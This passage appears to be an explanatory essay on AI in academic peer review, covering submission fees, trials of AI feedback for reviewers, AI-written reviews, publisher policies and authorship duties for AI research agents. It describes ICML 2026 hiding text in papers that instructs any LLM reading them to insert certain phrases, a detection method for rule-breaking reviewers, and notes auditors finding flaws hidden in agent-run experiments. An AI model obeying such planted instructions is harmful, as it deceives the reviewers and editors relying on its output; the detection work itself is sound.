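Fee income could pay for more reviewing, but not much at today's prices. If a journal sent half of its submissions to reviewers and each of those needed three reports, it would need an average of 1.5 reports per submission. A fee of $143 would then pay about $95 per report, before other costs. Fourie's data can't show whether such a payment would persuade anyone to review more.

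A fee also favors authors who most want to try a journal and can afford to, and they may not have the best papers. Fourie cites research showing that submission fees limit the choice of journals for accounting and finance authors with fewer resources. Of the 500 journals, 88 reported waivers for authors in low-income countries, but only 18 reported a student rate. An unfunded researcher in a rich country who is no longer a student may therefore have to pay in full.

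### AI help for reviewers

Conferences have tried to get more out of their reviewers instead of reducing submissions. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues gave reviewers AI feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. The system flagged vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and suggested improvements. Automatic tests screened the suggestions before reviewers saw them, and reviewers could ignore them.

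About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who compared versions without knowing which was which found them more informative. The trial did not measure whether the reviewers caught more errors. Reviewers also had to do slightly more work, so this kind of help can make reviews more useful to authors but does not let reviewers handle more papers.

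The AAAI-26 conference tested clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the report on the pilot, describes a survey of authors and reviewers about both kinds. The organisers asked whether a review had identified technical errors, made technical errors of its own or changed the respondent's evaluation of the paper. The answers show whether people found the reviews useful, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy, because an author may dislike a correct criticism and a reviewer may trust a mistaken one.

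An additional AI review also gives human reviewers and editors more to read. It can shorten the process only if it saves more time than it takes and, as Bichler and Gopal showed, only if new submissions don't use up the time saved.

Journals have begun to buy similar tools. In August 2026, Refine, a company founded by economists that sells an AI referee, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. In a paper on certification, Fourie distinguishes between two ways to use such a tool. As a last check on accepted papers, it can catch errors without affecting which papers the journal chooses. If journals instead use it to accept or reject papers that no expert has time to read, authors will have a reason to run it before submitting and fix whatever it flags.

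In Fourie's model, when some authors pay for those fixes and others do not, the value of the journal's certificate settles at

f + k / (1 − p),

where f is the fee for displaying it, k is the cost of fixing the flagged flaws, and p is the share of papers that experts read. If fixing costs $30, experts read a quarter of the papers and there is no fee, the certificate is worth $40. If it were worth more, every author with a flagged paper would pay for the fixes, and if it were worth less, none would. The certificate's price then reflects the cost of passing the check, even though some of the fixes may genuinely improve the papers.

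### Reviews that AI wrote

Many reviewers already use AI without help from the organisers. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, analysed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and estimated that AI had written 21% of them entirely. Its detector is a model trained to distinguish human-written texts from AI-written ones on the same subjects.

Detection errors are unlikely to explain most of the 21%. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, that would account for fewer than 760 of the roughly 15,900 it identified. But the software analyses only the wording, so the 21% could include both reviewers who read the paper carefully and asked an LLM to turn their rough notes into prose, and reviewers who left the judgement to an LLM by uploading the paper and copying the answer.

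To catch the second kind of reviewer more directly, the organisers of ICML 2026 hid text in the papers that people would not see but that told an LLM to include certain phrases in its review. Zhong reports that these watermarks flagged about 1% of all reviews as written by an LLM despite a policy against LLM-generated reviews, and that ICML rejected about 2% of submissions over these violations. The 1% is a minimum, since a reviewer could delete the phrases or copy only part of the paper into the LLM. Zhong expects the method to work less well as more reviewers learn about it.

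Publishers mostly object to reviewers sharing confidential manuscripts with AI systems or handing over the evaluation to them. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) records a discussion in which editors compared their policies. Wiley forbids reviewers from uploading a manuscript to an AI system or having one write the report, but lets them use AI to polish or organise their own thoughts. *Operations Research* bans uploads to systems that keep the data or train on it. The *Journal of Data Science* had no explicit policy. One panellist suggested that a secure system run by the journal or publisher would change the confidentiality problem, though it would not settle who should evaluate the manuscript.

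The same panel heard about a reviewer's report that recommended acceptance and was formatted in a way that made heavy AI use obvious. An editor who discards such a report has to find another reviewer, while one who keeps it may accept a paper that nobody has properly read. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) argues that bans on uploading papers are hard to enforce and already out of date. In its author's experience, few reviewers of economic theory read the proofs, so a reviewer who used AI to check the algebra and search for counterexamples might examine a paper more closely than one who followed the rules. The essay argues that people should direct these checks because they know the field and can decide where to be suspicious.

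**Rewards and penalties.** Organisers can also penalise careless reviewing. CVPR 2025 rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because their authors included reviewers who had abandoned their duties or submitted extremely poor reviews, some of them AI-generated. Zhong considers this too harsh for ordinary bad reviewing and proposes points that researchers could earn and spend at several conferences. A standard review might earn one point, while opting out of a review might require five and free registration 100. If researchers earned points just for finishing reviews, they could have AI write the reviews, so someone would still have to judge each review's quality.

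### Two models of AI in review

In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) models a journal whose reviewers can submit AI reports instead of making an effort themselves. These reports leave the editor with less reliable information. Better detection can push authors to put more resources into competing over polish, because they gain more from polishing a paper when a larger share of the reports reflect real effort.

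Suppose monitoring raises that share from 60% to 80% and nothing else changes. If the cost of polish rises with the square of the amount, as in one of Hakobyan's cases, authors polish a third more, at 78% greater cost. Hakobyan also assumes that a journal cannot keep a reform that leaves its authors worse off, because they submit voluntarily. An editor might then have to offer authors something in return for monitoring, such as a higher acceptance rate. That conclusion would be weaker if authors valued careful reviews for their own sake.

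Gans studies a journal that commissions an AI assessment and must decide who should see it. According to the summary of the main result in Fourie's paper on certification, showing the assessment to every reviewer can make each of them more accurate but still leave the editor knowing less. The reviewers all absorb the same mistakes, so the editor can no longer use one report to correct another.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Three reviewers judge a paper independently, each with an average squared error of 1. The AI assessment is less accurate, with an average squared error of 2. Anyone who sees it combines it sensibly with their own view, and the editor combines whatever reports arrive.

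| Who sees the AI assessment | Squared error of a reviewer who sees it | Squared error of the editor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.33 |
| All three reviewers | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| One reviewer | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Only the editor | – | 0.29 |

If all three reviewers see the AI assessment, its errors enter the editor's conclusion three times, rather than once if only one reviewer or the editor sees it, in which case the editor also gains a fourth opinion. A much more accurate AI would help even if everyone saw its assessment. At a conference like AAAI-26, human reviewers should probably finish their own reports before they read the AI review. Asking reviewers whether the AI review helped them would not reveal the repeated errors, because each reviewer would individually be more accurate.

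### Who answers for AI-assisted work

Authors would still have a duty to check what they submit, even with submission limits and better reviewing. arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the paper meets arXiv's standards. In May 2026, Dietterich reminded them in a post reproduced by ScienceAlert that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated."

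In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an AI agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. In Pennock's view, the scientists who use one must oversee it carefully, disclose what it contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. Pennock also objects to calling these systems "scientists".

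Disclosure is the easiest of these duties and gives readers the least information. A statement that an agent ran the analysis does not show whether anyone examined the code. Authors would help readers more by saying which parts they checked and how, and by keeping the agent's records so that others could look for experiments missing from the paper. The auditors in the study by Luo and colleagues needed such records to find most of the hidden flaws.

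Enforcement is harder. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts about whether arXiv's staff can police falsified, plagiarised or nonsensical papers on such a scale. A one-year ban may deter authors who leave obvious traces of careless AI use, but someone has to notice those traces. A well-written paper with a faulty analysis has no such traces to notice.

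Making every author responsible for the whole paper also works badly for large teams, since a statistician may be unable to judge a colleague's microscopy. Teams could at least name, for each part, one person who had checked it. If checking an agent's work properly took 40 hours per paper, someone who did nothing else could take responsibility for about four papers a month, and someone who also taught and ran a laboratory would seldom reach arXiv's limit of two.
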